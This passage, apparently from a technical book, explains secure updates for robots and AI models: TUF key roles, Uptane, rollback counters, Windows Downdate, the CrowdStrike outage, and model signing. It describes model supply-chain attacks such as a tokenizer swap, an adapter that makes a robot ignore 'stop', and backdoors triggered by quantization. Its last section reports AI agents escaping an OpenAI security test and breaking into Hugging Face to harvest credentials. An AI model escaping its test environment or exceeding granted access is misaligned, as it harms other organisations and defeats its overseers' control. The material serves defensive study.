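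Some organisations create their keys in public. According to The Update Framework's *News*, the Python Software Foundation live-streamed its key generation in October 2020, and Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, did the same in June 2021. Viewers could see how the keys were created, but not where the keyholders kept them afterwards.

The software that counts signatures can also have bugs. OSV's *go-tuf improperly validates the configured threshold for delegations* (2026) describes one in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF. If a compromised or badly configured repository set the signature threshold to 0, go-tuf accepted files with no valid signature. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity, and version 2.3.1 fixes it.

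The flaw became public on January 21, 2026, when NVD published *CVE-2026-23992* (2026). The TUF specification's wording had been "an integer number of keys", which allows 0. *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) changed this to a positive integer in a version dated January 22.

### Replacing a stolen key

If a thief gets one of the targets keys, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that leaves it out and lists a replacement. Robots that receive this file stop counting the stolen key's signatures. The maker can also replace keys on a regular schedule, in case a theft has gone unnoticed.

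Replacing the root keys takes more care, because a robot must use the old keys to verify the new ones. If root file 1 has a threshold of two and root file 2 has a threshold of three, file 2 needs signatures from at least two of the keys in file 1 and at least three of the keys in file 2. A robot that spent three years in storage downloads every root file it missed and checks each against the one before, so the maker has to keep all its old root files available.

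Software for small devices may skip this sequence. The file format in Unplugged's *update bundle.proto* lets a device go directly to the root file that comes with an update, without checking the versions in between. This saves downloads, but a device that has missed several key changes may have none of the keys that signed the newest root file.

An attacker who controls the update server can also withhold the new root file. Robots would then keep accepting the stolen key until their current root file expired. A short expiry time limits this danger, but it forces people to take the root keys out of storage more often, which gives thieves more chances to steal them. Samuel and colleagues accept root files that last several years.

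A *fast-forward attack* can block updates even after the maker has replaced the keys. If the intruder signs a snapshot with version number 2,000,000,000, every robot that accepted it will reject the maker's genuine snapshot 62 as a downgrade. TUF solves this by having the robot delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever a new root file changes the keys for those roles.

None of this works if a thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold. The specification describes safe recovery as nearly impossible in that case and advises assuming that the attacker has already installed malware on the affected machines. The maker has to deliver the new keys by another route, which for a robot probably means having a technician install them over a cable.

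### Uptane: an update system for machines with many controllers

A car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that control parts such as the brakes, the locks and the engine. They may need different firmware, and the right combination can vary from car to car. TUF gives every device the same metadata, so its developers and the car industry needed a way to address individual vehicles.

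Uptane, a standard based on TUF, uses two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles. The *image repository* holds the firmware. People manage it with offline keys and might change it every two weeks or every month. The *director repository* selects the images each car should install. It runs automatically, using online keys and a database of vehicles and their parts.

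An update begins when the car sends the director a signed report of the software on each controller. The director compares the report with its database, works out which images are compatible, and signs instructions for that one car. The car's main update computer, the *Primary*, checks that the image repository has signed the same images, then passes the images and metadata to the other controllers, the *Secondaries*.

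This check is called *full verification*. An intruder who takes over the director cannot get new code past it without the image repository's offline keys, but could still choose among images the maker has signed and might pick two that do not work together.

Some controllers are too slow or have too little memory for full verification, so Uptane lets Secondaries use *partial verification*, which checks only the director's targets file. According to Uptane's deployment guide, someone with the director's targets key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on such a controller. The controller also has no truly secure way to stop trusting a stolen key, because it does not process the root files that replace keys.

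A robot has much the same structure. The warehouse robot's main computer could act as the Primary, with the chips in the wheels and gripper as Secondaries. The gripper chip enforces the force limit, so it can do more harm than many larger parts, yet it may have only enough computing power for partial verification. A maker could choose a faster chip or stop updating the gripper over the air. Uptane forbids over-the-air updates for any controller that cannot verify them at all.

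Uptane's documented use is in road vehicles. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021) lists Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system used by many large carmakers, and products from the suppliers Airbiquity and HERE. The current standard suggests that Uptane could also suit automated shuttles, medical devices and autonomous aircraft. These suggestions do not show that any robot maker has adopted Uptane.

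A robot would also need a reliable clock, as a car does. If the clock runs far ahead, the robot treats valid metadata as expired and cannot update. If the clock runs far behind, an attacker can use expired metadata to freeze the robot on old software. The deployment guide recommends authenticated time servers and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals. A robot in a warehouse without internet access would have to get the time from a source on site, which would also need protection.

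### Which roles would have helped

The root role would have helped Fedora the most. If the root keys had been stored away from the signing server, Fedora could have introduced a replacement key without relying on the one the intruder might have had.

At Red Hat, a threshold of two for the targets role could have stopped the malicious OpenSSH packages if the second key had been on another system and its holder had checked what they were signing. Afterwards, Red Hat could have used the root role to replace the key and the targets role to sign a new targets file without the malicious packages. Computers that received the new metadata would then have refused to install them. The timestamp role would have limited how long an attacker could hide the new metadata, but it would not have prevented the signing.

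The ShadowHammer attack on Asus, which used tampered but validly signed software, shows the limits of signing thresholds. Requiring a second signer helps if the attackers control only one key. But if they alter a file before it reaches the signers, and nobody compares it with the source code, both people sign the altered version. The root role could later withdraw a stolen key, but it can't detect the tampered file.

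Samuel and colleagues assume that a maker's internal processes are secure, and Uptane explicitly excludes attacks on the build system. The Uptane standard recommends also using tools such as in-toto, which records the steps from source code to finished package so that others can check them. With such a record, a signer could refuse to sign a gripper image that was not built from the code the engineers had reviewed.

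## Rollback as a repair and as an attack

When a maker withdraws a bad release, robots stop installing it, but those already running it still need a different version, usually the previous one. Engineers call returning to an earlier version a rollback, and they use the same word for an attack. "Rollback support" therefore means that a product can return to an earlier version, while "rollback protection" means that it blocks such a return.

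In a *recovery rollback*, the owner or maker deliberately returns a system to an earlier working version after a bad update, as OpenAI did when it went back to an earlier GPT-4o. In a *downgrade attack*, an attacker forces the device back to a validly signed version with a known flaw. The device may go through the same steps and end up with the same file in both cases.

A signature check can't distinguish a rollback meant as a repair from one meant as an attack, because an old signature stays valid. If release 5.4 of a robot's software fixes a security hole in 5.3, robots still accept 5.3 as genuine. The maker could tell robots to stop trusting the key that signed 5.3, but the robots would then reject every other file signed with that key.

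The version numbers in The Update Framework stop an attacker from replaying old metadata to the update agent. But an attacker who can write to the robot's storage can install the old system without the agent. The boot code therefore needs its own check for outdated versions.

### How a device returns to a working version

A device with only one copy of its system has to overwrite that copy to update it, and if the power fails halfway, it may have nothing left to start. *A/B slots* avoid this by keeping two copies. If the warehouse robot runs 5.3 from slot A, an update to 5.4 might go like this:

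1. The update agent writes 5.4 to slot B while the robot keeps working from slot A.
2. The agent marks slot B as the one to try next, allows it three attempts, and restarts the robot.
3. The boot code uses up one attempt, checks the signature on slot B and starts it. This is a *trial boot*.
4. Release 5.4 runs a *health check*. It might confirm that the motor controllers respond, that the camera delivers images and that the gripper stays within its force limit.
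5. If every test passes, 5.4 marks slot B as successful. If the attempts run out first, the boot code goes back to slot A.

Frozen software can't report that it failed a health check. A *watchdog timer* covers this case. It is a circuit that counts down from, say, 60 seconds and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the timer. If 5.4 freezes, the resets stop and the robot restarts, which uses up another attempt. After the third failed attempt, the robot returns to 5.3 without anyone touching it. The arm should be parked throughout, because a restart could interrupt a movement.

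The health check should also test whether the robot can contact the update server. Otherwise, an update that breaks only the network connection would pass, and the robot could not download a fix.

Sometimes neither slot works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this situation in SP 800-193, its guidelines for resilient firmware, which it published in final form in May 2018. The draft version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), sets out three principles: *protection* keeps firmware and critical data from unauthorised change, *detection* identifies when they have been corrupted, and *recovery* restores them. The guidelines are aimed at PCs, servers and network equipment, though according to the draft they should also apply to other systems.

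A robot could follow the recovery principle with a small *recovery image*, stored where the normal system cannot write. The image needs only enough code to fetch a full update, check its signature and install it. Without the signature check, an attacker could use the recovery image to install anything. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to the open-source PC firmware EDK II, describes such a check.

According to AMI, a firmware supplier, a "Protected" platform under SP 800-193 guards its firmware but may be unable to restore it. A "Recoverable" platform can detect corruption and repair it, and a "Resilient" one meets all the guidelines. A robot that rejects every forged update but stays inoperable after a faulty genuine one would reach the "Protected" level at best.

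A hash check can detect a corrupted file but not a bad release. If the maker ships a version 5.4 that crashes, the file on the robot is exactly the one the maker signed, so it passes the check. The draft also allows recovery when an authorised party orders it, and a robot with a bad release depends on such an order or on its health check.

### A minimum version that the boot code enforces

The boot code can block rollback to a vulnerable release by rejecting any release whose security version number is below the minimum stored on the device. The maker raises the security version number when a release fixes a vulnerability. Because the maker's signature covers this number, an attacker cannot relabel an old release as a new one.

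The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* documents a widely available version of this scheme. It calls the number a rollback index, and a device accepts a system only if

rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for every n

The letter n identifies a part of the system, and each part can have its own number. In the project's example, slot A has the numbers 42 and 101, and slot B has 43 and 103. A device with stored values of 42 and 101 can start either slot. When the stored values rise to 43 and 103, it can start only slot B. It would also reject slot A if the stored values were 43 and 101, because one number below its stored minimum is enough for rejection.

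An attacker who could edit the stored values would set them to zero, so it matters where they are stored. Some chips count by burning fuses, which cannot be restored, so the count can never go down. However, a chip with 32 fuses for this purpose can raise the count only 32 times. Android Verified Boot requires only *tamper-evident* storage, in which the boot code can detect any change made by the operating system. According to U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, this open-source bootloader can keep the values in a Replay Protected Memory Block, an area of a flash chip that accepts only writes authenticated with a secret key.

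An Android device resets all its stored values to zero when its owner unlocks it to install other software, and again when the owner locks it. The owner has to confirm each step in person, and unlocking erases all user data. This is a reasonable safeguard for a phone that stays in someone's pocket, but it is weaker for a robot left overnight in a hotel corridor, because a stranger can press the buttons too.

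Rollback protection doesn't always cover every chip. In a robot, the wheel and gripper controllers have their own firmware, and an old version there could bring back an unsafe force limit. An early version of the Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity*, part of the rules for Android devices, strongly recommended rollback protection for the main system but used the weaker "should" for components with their own firmware, such as a modem or camera. A later version made the protection mandatory for the main system. Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193* reports that NIST's earlier guidelines for PC boot firmware, SP 800-147, also recommended rollback protection without requiring it.

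A maker can also include the rollback check and get no protection from it. Android's build tools set the rollback index to 0 unless the maker chooses another value, and if every release has index 0, every release passes the check, including older ones.

### When the counter blocks the repair

Releases 5.2 and 5.3 of the robot's software have security version 3. Release 5.4 fixes a vulnerability, so the maker gives it security version 4.

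| Release | Security version | Can it start when the stored minimum is 3? | Can it start when the stored minimum is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 5.3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 5.4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

While the minimum is 3, the robot can move between the three releases. Suppose it installs 5.4 in slot B and immediately raises the minimum to 4, but 5.4 crashes soon after starting. The boot code then tries slot A and rejects 5.3 because its number is 3, below the new minimum. That copy is undamaged and would run, but the robot has no system left that it is allowed to start.

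The robot can keep the minimum at 3 until 5.4 has passed its trial, so that 5.3 can still start if 5.4 fails. Android Verified Boot recommends this for systems that go back only when an update fails. The stored minimum rises only for a slot marked as successful, and in one suggested design the boot code raises it at the next restart.

The delay also helps an attacker. Someone who jams the robot's wireless connection during the health check could make a working 5.4 fail and send the robot back to the security hole in 5.3. A longer trial gives the attacker more time to do this, but a shorter one misses slow faults. If a memory leak crashes 5.4 after 40 hours, a 24-hour trial won't catch it, and the robot may have raised the minimum version by then. A 72-hour trial would catch it but leave 5.3 available to attackers for three days. If the boot code raises the minimum only at a restart, a robot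 that runs for months without restarting stays open to a downgrade all that time.

Android's documentation has another rule for systems whose owners may return to the previous version at any time. The device sets the minimum to the highest value that still lets every bootable slot start. With 5.3 in one slot and 5.4 in the other, that value is 3, and it stays at 3 until something newer replaces 5.3. Until then, both the owner and an attacker can roll the device back to 5.3. The device also has to verify both slots at every start, which takes time.

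**Keeping a patched fallback.** The maker can prepare release 5.3.1, which adds only the security fix to 5.3, and give it security version 4. The robot installs and runs 5.3.1, raises the minimum security version to 4, and only then installs 5.4 in the other slot. If 5.4 fails, even weeks later, the robot can return to 5.3.1 without reintroducing the vulnerability.

This means testing and delivering two releases instead of one. It also fails if the security fix causes the crash, since both releases contain it. But it gives owners the security patch without the other changes in 5.4, an option many would want anyway.

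The maker can correct the fault and send out a new release, 5.4.1, also with security version 4. The counter won't block it, because no older version has to start. But the robots may stand idle while engineers find the fault, fix it and test the result. A robot that crashes before it connects to the network can't download 5.4.1 and needs its recovery image or a technician.

Delaying the counter has little downside, so makers should probably do it. For robots that a warehouse cannot do without for a day, the patched fallback seems worth the second round of testing. Makers should avoid signing the old 5.3 code again under a new name with security version 4. Because the maker assigns that number regardless of what the code contains, robots would accept the old code and the vulnerability would return.

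### Windows Downdate

In August 2024 the security researcher Alon Leviev showed at two hacker conferences that his tool, Windows Downdate, could return an up-to-date Windows computer to old, vulnerable components. TechRadar's *This cyberattack downgrades your version of Windows to one unprotected against attacks* reports that he had found a flaw in Windows Update that let him take over the entire update process and install older versions of drivers, shared program libraries and the kernel.

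The computer still reported that it was fully updated. It could not download further updates, and recovery and scanning tools detected nothing unusual. This is the most worrying finding for anyone who manages a fleet, because a dashboard that collects each machine's reported version would have shown nothing wrong. A machine's own report is therefore weak evidence that it has a fix installed.

An attacker needs administrator privileges to downgrade protected files, according to Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024), so the attack does not give an outsider access to a computer. It still matters because VBS is meant to keep some secrets safe even from an administrator. Leviev told Help Net Security that less privileged parts of Windows could update components in more privileged ones (*“Perfect” Windows downgrade attack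 turns fixed vulnerabilities into zero-days*, 2024). Microsoft announced the VBS features in 2015, so the weakness had existed for almost a decade.

According to ReversingLabs, Microsoft fixed the two flaws in August and October 2024. The August fix, for the VBS flaw CVE-2024-21302, did not protect everyone who installed that month's updates, because Microsoft left it to administrators to deploy its policy for blocking outdated VBS files.

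They had reason to hesitate, because the policy locks itself into the computer's firmware. The owner then can't return to a Windows version from before the policy by uninstalling updates or using a restore point, and reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock. A computer that someone takes back too far won't start, shows no error message and may restart repeatedly. The fix is to turn off Secure Boot. Microsoft also tells administrators to update their rescue disks and recovery environment beforehand, because these also contain old Windows files and may stop working. The same applies to a robot's recovery image. If the image's security version is 3 and the boot code requires 4, the robot can't start from it.

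In April 2025 Microsoft added a milder policy to the guidance, and this one is on by default. It blocks old VBS files while it is loaded, but the computer can still start after the owner uninstalls an update. By July 2025 it covered all supported versions from the first release of Windows 10 onwards. Administrators who value protection that lasts across restarts over easy recovery can still deploy the strict policy.

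### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

A failed update can do as much damage as an attack. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches company computers for signs of a break-in. Part of Falcon, called the sensor, runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code occasionally and far more often sends it new detection rules, in data files called channel files.

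At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a new version of Channel File 291. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the type of rule in this file listed 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matched any value, so the sensor did not need to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

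Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests also used a wildcard in the 21st place. CrowdStrike's validation program compared the new rules with the definition, which specified 21 values, and passed them. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' computers since March, which added to the engineers' confidence.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

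CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that first connected after that were unaffected, but the withdrawal did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in the start-up of Windows, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded the good file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart to give the computer another chance to download it, preferably over a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a special repair mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, this could also require a 48-digit recovery key, which the customer's IT department had to find. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025) also notes that many systems needed manual work.

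By July 24, the number of sensors online was more than 97% of the previous week's level. By July 29 it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. The repair was ready after 78 minutes but took about ten days to reach nearly every machine. These figures cover sensors that report to CrowdStrike and don't include a count of the machines that people repaired by hand.

The company already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to channel files, so a customer who deliberately ran an older sensor could still receive the faulty rules within minutes. Makers of robots and AI filters could easily make the same exception, since a new rule or a changed threshold looks harmless compared with new code.

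CrowdStrike's sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the company's tests try a specific value in every field. Vice president Adam Meyers told a US House subcommittee, according to SecurityWeek, that the company now releases rules to gradually larger groups and can withdraw them before a fault spreads. Customers can also decide when and where their computers receive new rules.

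CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now recognise a series of crashes and switch into a safe mode. This serves the same purpose as the trial boot and automatic return, and it addresses the reason so many machines had to be repaired in person. Customers can also pin their computers to a particular version of the rules, though pinned computers presumably won't detect newer attacks. All of these descriptions come from the company itself.

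### Data that the old version cannot read

A/B slots might not have rescued the crashed computers. Devices with two slots usually have one data area that both systems share. If the faulty rules had been in that area, the old system would have loaded the same file and crashed too. For virtual machines in the cloud, CrowdStrike suggested restoring a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the whole disk, from before 04:09 UTC. That removes the faulty file along with everything else written since.

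Shared data also causes trouble when the new version has changed its format. Release 5.3 might store the gripper's force limit in whole newtons, as 20. Release 5.4 needs finer steps, so at its first start it converts the value to tenths of a newton and stores 200. The robot later returns to 5.3, which reads the 200 as newtons:

200 newtons instead of 20, ten times the intended limit

A file that 5.3 couldn't read at all would be safer, because the robot would stop with an error. The maker can ensure this by putting a format number at the start of the file and having each release reject any format it doesn't support.

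For the return to work, the maker has to plan for it before releasing 5.4. Version 5.4 can keep using the old format during its trial and convert the data only when the robot raises the stored minimum. Alternatively, the robot can save a copy of the data before converting it. Restoring that copy erases whatever the robot has recorded since, such as changes to its map, and brings back old settings. If the owner replaced the factory password after the update, restoring the copy brings the factory password back, and the owner has in effect carried out a small downgrade attack on the robot.

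The patched fallback is a tidier solution. If 5.3.1 can read both formats, the robot can go back from 5.4 at any time and keep its current data. The maker should still test this by updating a robot, using it for a few days, changing some settings and then rolling it back. CrowdStrike's list of improvements after the outage included tests of both updating and rolling back.

Some newer versions of Windows tie the encryption keys for VBS-protected data to the version of the default policy, so an attacker who rolls back both the policy and the system files can't decrypt the data. This would also prevent an owner who uninstalls a bad update from reading the data, so Microsoft added a grace period that allows a rollback of one update package, except on computers with the strict policy.

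## Signing model files

The firmware updates described so far were mostly single files, but a model usually arrives as a folder. Its weights may fill several large files, or *shards*. The folder also contains a configuration file, often some code that loads everything, and a *tokenizer*, which turns text into the numbers a language model reads. Many models also have a *chat template*, which arranges the system prompt and the user's words in the format the model expects. Some have *adapters*, small files of extra weights that change the model's behaviour without changing the shards.

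An attacker can change what the model does through any of these files. If someone swaps the tokenizer's numbers for "left" and "right", the warehouse robot turns the wrong way, but a signature that covers only the weights is still valid because the weights haven't changed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses this gap. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open *model hubs*, the websites where people share models. Developers there treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may edit.

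Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users could still mix signed files, such as new weights and an old tokenizer. A publisher that packs everything into one signed archive instead has to sign and redistribute many gigabytes after correcting one line of configuration.

### One signature for a whole folder

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, later set out its signature format as a specification. For the robot's language model, the process runs like this:

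1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, using a standard layout for claims about software, the *in-toto statement*.
3. The publisher signs the list.
4. The tool puts the list, the signature and the material needed to check it into one small file, the *Sigstore bundle*. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. A user downloads the folder and the bundle, and tells the tool whose signature to expect.
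6. The tool checks that the signature comes from that signer, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

Red Hat tried this on Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The signed folder passed the check, but failed it after Red Hat deleted the configuration file.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong because anyone can sign a model. An attacker could publish an altered copy under an account with a similar name, and the signature would be valid for that account. The user has to learn the right account name from somewhere other than the download page.

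Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, when a company selects it for use, and when a developer builds another model from it. They say that hubs otherwise give no indication that an uploaded model matches the one its developers trained.

### Held keys, certificates and Sigstore

The publisher can sign the list in three main ways.

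| Method | What the publisher protects | What the user must know | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held key | A secret key, possibly for years | The matching public key | The thief can sign until every user stops trusting the key |
| Certificate | A secret key, which an authority has linked to the publisher's name | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | The authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only users whose software checks for revocations |
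| Sigstore | An account with an identity provider such as GitHub | The account name and the provider | The thief can sign until the publisher recovers the account, and each signature appears in a public log |

With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, publishers don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links a new key to that account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a *transparency log*, a public record where entries can be added but not changed or removed.

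The log lets people check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the entry's date shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was still valid. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure, called a *Merkle tree*, lets users confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. In a log with 1,024 entries, 10 hashes are enough to prove this, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

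The log can also expose a stolen account, but only if the owner checks it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

### An altered shard and an extra adapter

Suppose the robot's model has four files, and an attacker changes a single weight in the second shard. With the hashes shortened to four characters, the user's tool might find this:

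| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Shard 2 | b27c | 60e1 |
| Tokenizer | 91d4 | 91d4 |
| Configuration | 0ce8 | 0ce8 |

The second row does not match, so the tool rejects the model. As with a firmware manifest, correcting the list would break its signature.

An attacker could also leave all four files alone and add an adapter that makes the robot ignore the word "stop". Every hash on the list would still match, so the tool can detect the attack only by checking for files that aren't on the list. Users can turn that check off with an option, mentioned in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore unsigned files in the model's folder. The option is convenient for people who keep their own notes or adapters there, but if the robot's software loads every adapter it finds, the model passes verification and runs with the attacker's weights.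 The tool doesn't check adapters in other folders at all.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some systems combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while they run. The operator of such a system would have to check each part and the choice of parts.

### Quantized models

*Quantization* stores each weight with less precision so that a model fits on a smaller computer. With steps of 0.1, the weights 0.12, 0.47 and −0.31 become the whole numbers 1, 5 and −3, which stand for 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3. This produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature no longer matches.

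People who run models on their own computers typically download a quantized version, usually from someone other than the original developer. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), a signature from that person would show who made the smaller file, but not that it came from the developer's weights. A dishonest quantizer could alter the model and still sign it validly. To rule this out, somebody has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file.

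Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections on the Hugging Face hub in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two had no GGUF weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the quantization with confidence. By a generous count, 148 had their original weights and any calibration data available. They lacked a record of how the quantization program was built, including the compiler settings and processor type. GGUF has no field for these details, so the format is partly responsible for the result.

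The build matters because processors can round at different points in a calculation. Take 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.1, keeping two significant digits:

rounding after each step: 1.3 × 1.7 = 2.21, rounded to 2.2, and 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1

rounding once at the end: 2.21 − 2.1 = 0.11

A difference this small can change the step size the program chooses for a block of weights, which then changes the stored numbers.

The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four collections by one publisher. They succeeded with one using only the information on the model pages. When they also supplied the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They never found the right settings for the eighth, which came from an older release of the program. They also could not recreate a file of calibration data from its published source text,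 so publishers need to supply the file itself.

In a separate test on two types of computer, a single compiler setting made the results agree. On one small model, the setting worsened the standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, which was within the measurement error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program that most of these collections rely on, did not use the setting by default.

A checker could instead accept small differences as rounding, but an attacker could then hide changes among them. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as normal variation. Carefully chosen changes are more dangerous. By editing the numbers for one word, they made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edit, though requiring an exact match would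 have exposed it.

Even an exact match can't help if the original developer is the attacker. Other researchers have prepared full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An honest quantizer then produces the harmful version, and anyone who repeats the work gets the same file. Liu and Tsai did not get the published attack to work in a preliminary run on a small model, so it may be harder to carry out than described.

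### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026, publishers could easily sign models, but users still had to arrange most of the checking themselves.

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the hubs. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but its undated security documentation describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. NVIDIA's NIM software, which runs the models, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums. However, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the signature check as a separate procedure that requires the user to install another tool.

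The evidence that Kaggle, Google's hub, has adopted the format is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that the partners "integrated" the format into Kaggle, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, describes Kaggle as "actively adopting" it.

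| Where | Announced | Available | Checked by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NGC | Signing of all NVIDIA's own models | Signatures and a checking tool | Checksums in NIM, but not signatures |
| Kaggle | Integration of the OpenSSF format | A prototype | In the prototype |
| Hugging Face | No integration announcement found | Publishers can upload a signature file with a model | No documented check found |
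| Red Hat | Support for checks on company servers | A checking program in Trusted Artifact Signer | Only for workloads that an administrator has labelled |

The Red Hat entry comes from *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers. More generally, it found that publishers have begun to sign their models, but anyone who downloads one must still check the signature manually. An attacker who replaces a signed model will therefore still fool anyone who skips the check.

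### What a signature cannot show about training

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that open models carry serious supply-chain risks. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or a developer might train one with vulnerable software or on poisoned or restricted data. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign models and prove certain facts about the data they used.

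Signing protects best against someone replacing a model file, because a user who knows the right publisher and checks the signature will notice the swap. But a publisher who doesn't know that the training data was poisoned will sign the finished model in good faith. A signature wouldn't have prevented the update that made GPT-4o flatter users either, since OpenAI itself released it. Signatures can still help after someone finds such a problem, because they identify exactly which files came from which publisher.

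A publisher that wants to say anything about training has to sign further claims. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement about how a model was made, such as which data and software were used. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, says the OpenSSF tool should support such statements in future releases. How the attestations should fit together is still open. In a discussion on the project's website, a contributor using the name ralphbean asks whether the model's signature should also cover the hashes of its other attestations.

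*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The record for the weights contains the hash of the training record, the record for a quantized model refers to the original weights, and so on. With the record for an answer, a customer could check that the provider claims to have used the promised model and not a cheaper one.

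The developer can use the tree to prove that a particular document is in the recorded collection, but the same method can't prove that a document is absent, or that the developer trained the model on that collection and nothing else. The draft's sample record also states that all data is licensed and that screening flagged no documents, but a developer could sign both statements even if they were false.

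For quantized models, Sharif suggests recording how much each layer differs from the original and rejecting models with unusually large differences. The carefully chosen edits that Liu and Tsai tested could be small enough to pass this check. A model prepared to misbehave after quantization would also pass, because the quantization itself is done correctly.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard. "Standards Track" on its first page is the status Sharif intends it to have. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and the March 2026 version expired on October 2.

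### When a publisher withdraws a signed model

Suppose the robot's maker signs model 3 in March and discovers in June that a certain phrase makes the model ignore the stop command. The maker publishes model 4 and removes model 3 from its website. In September a warehouse finds model 3 on another site and checks it. The files match the list and the signature belongs to the maker, so the check succeeds.

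Sigstore signatures remain valid by design after the short-lived certificate expires, because otherwise people couldn't check a model more than a few minutes after its release. But Maruseac and colleagues describe no expiry date or withdrawal notice for the model itself in their introduction to the format. They hope to add details such as the model's version, which would let the warehouse's staff check that they have model 3 but not find out that model 4 exists.

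Telling users to stop trusting the maker's account would also block model 4, and the maker cannot delete the signature from the public log. Sharif's draft covers revocation only for the keys that sign a model's answers. It also lets a customer compare the model's hash with a set of "known-good model versions", but doesn't explain how the customer would get a current set.

The Update Framework could fill this gap. The maker would sign a new targets file that leaves out model 3, and a robot that checks for updates every day would soon receive it. The robot would still need a rule for what to do with the copy already on its disk, particularly if removing that copy would leave it without a working model.

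Someone who downloaded the model to a laptop and never checks for updates would not learn from any of this that it had been withdrawn. Users of most downloaded models have to find out from the publisher's announcements or the model's page on the hub.

### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. They got in with a malicious dataset that ran code when Hugging Face's servers processed it, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems.

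The intruders do not appear to have altered any stored model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or the applications that users host on the site. The company is more definite about its own software packages and container images, which it "verified clean". Elastic, a security company, summarises later findings that the intruders accessed five customer datasets and that there was no evidence of changes to other public content.

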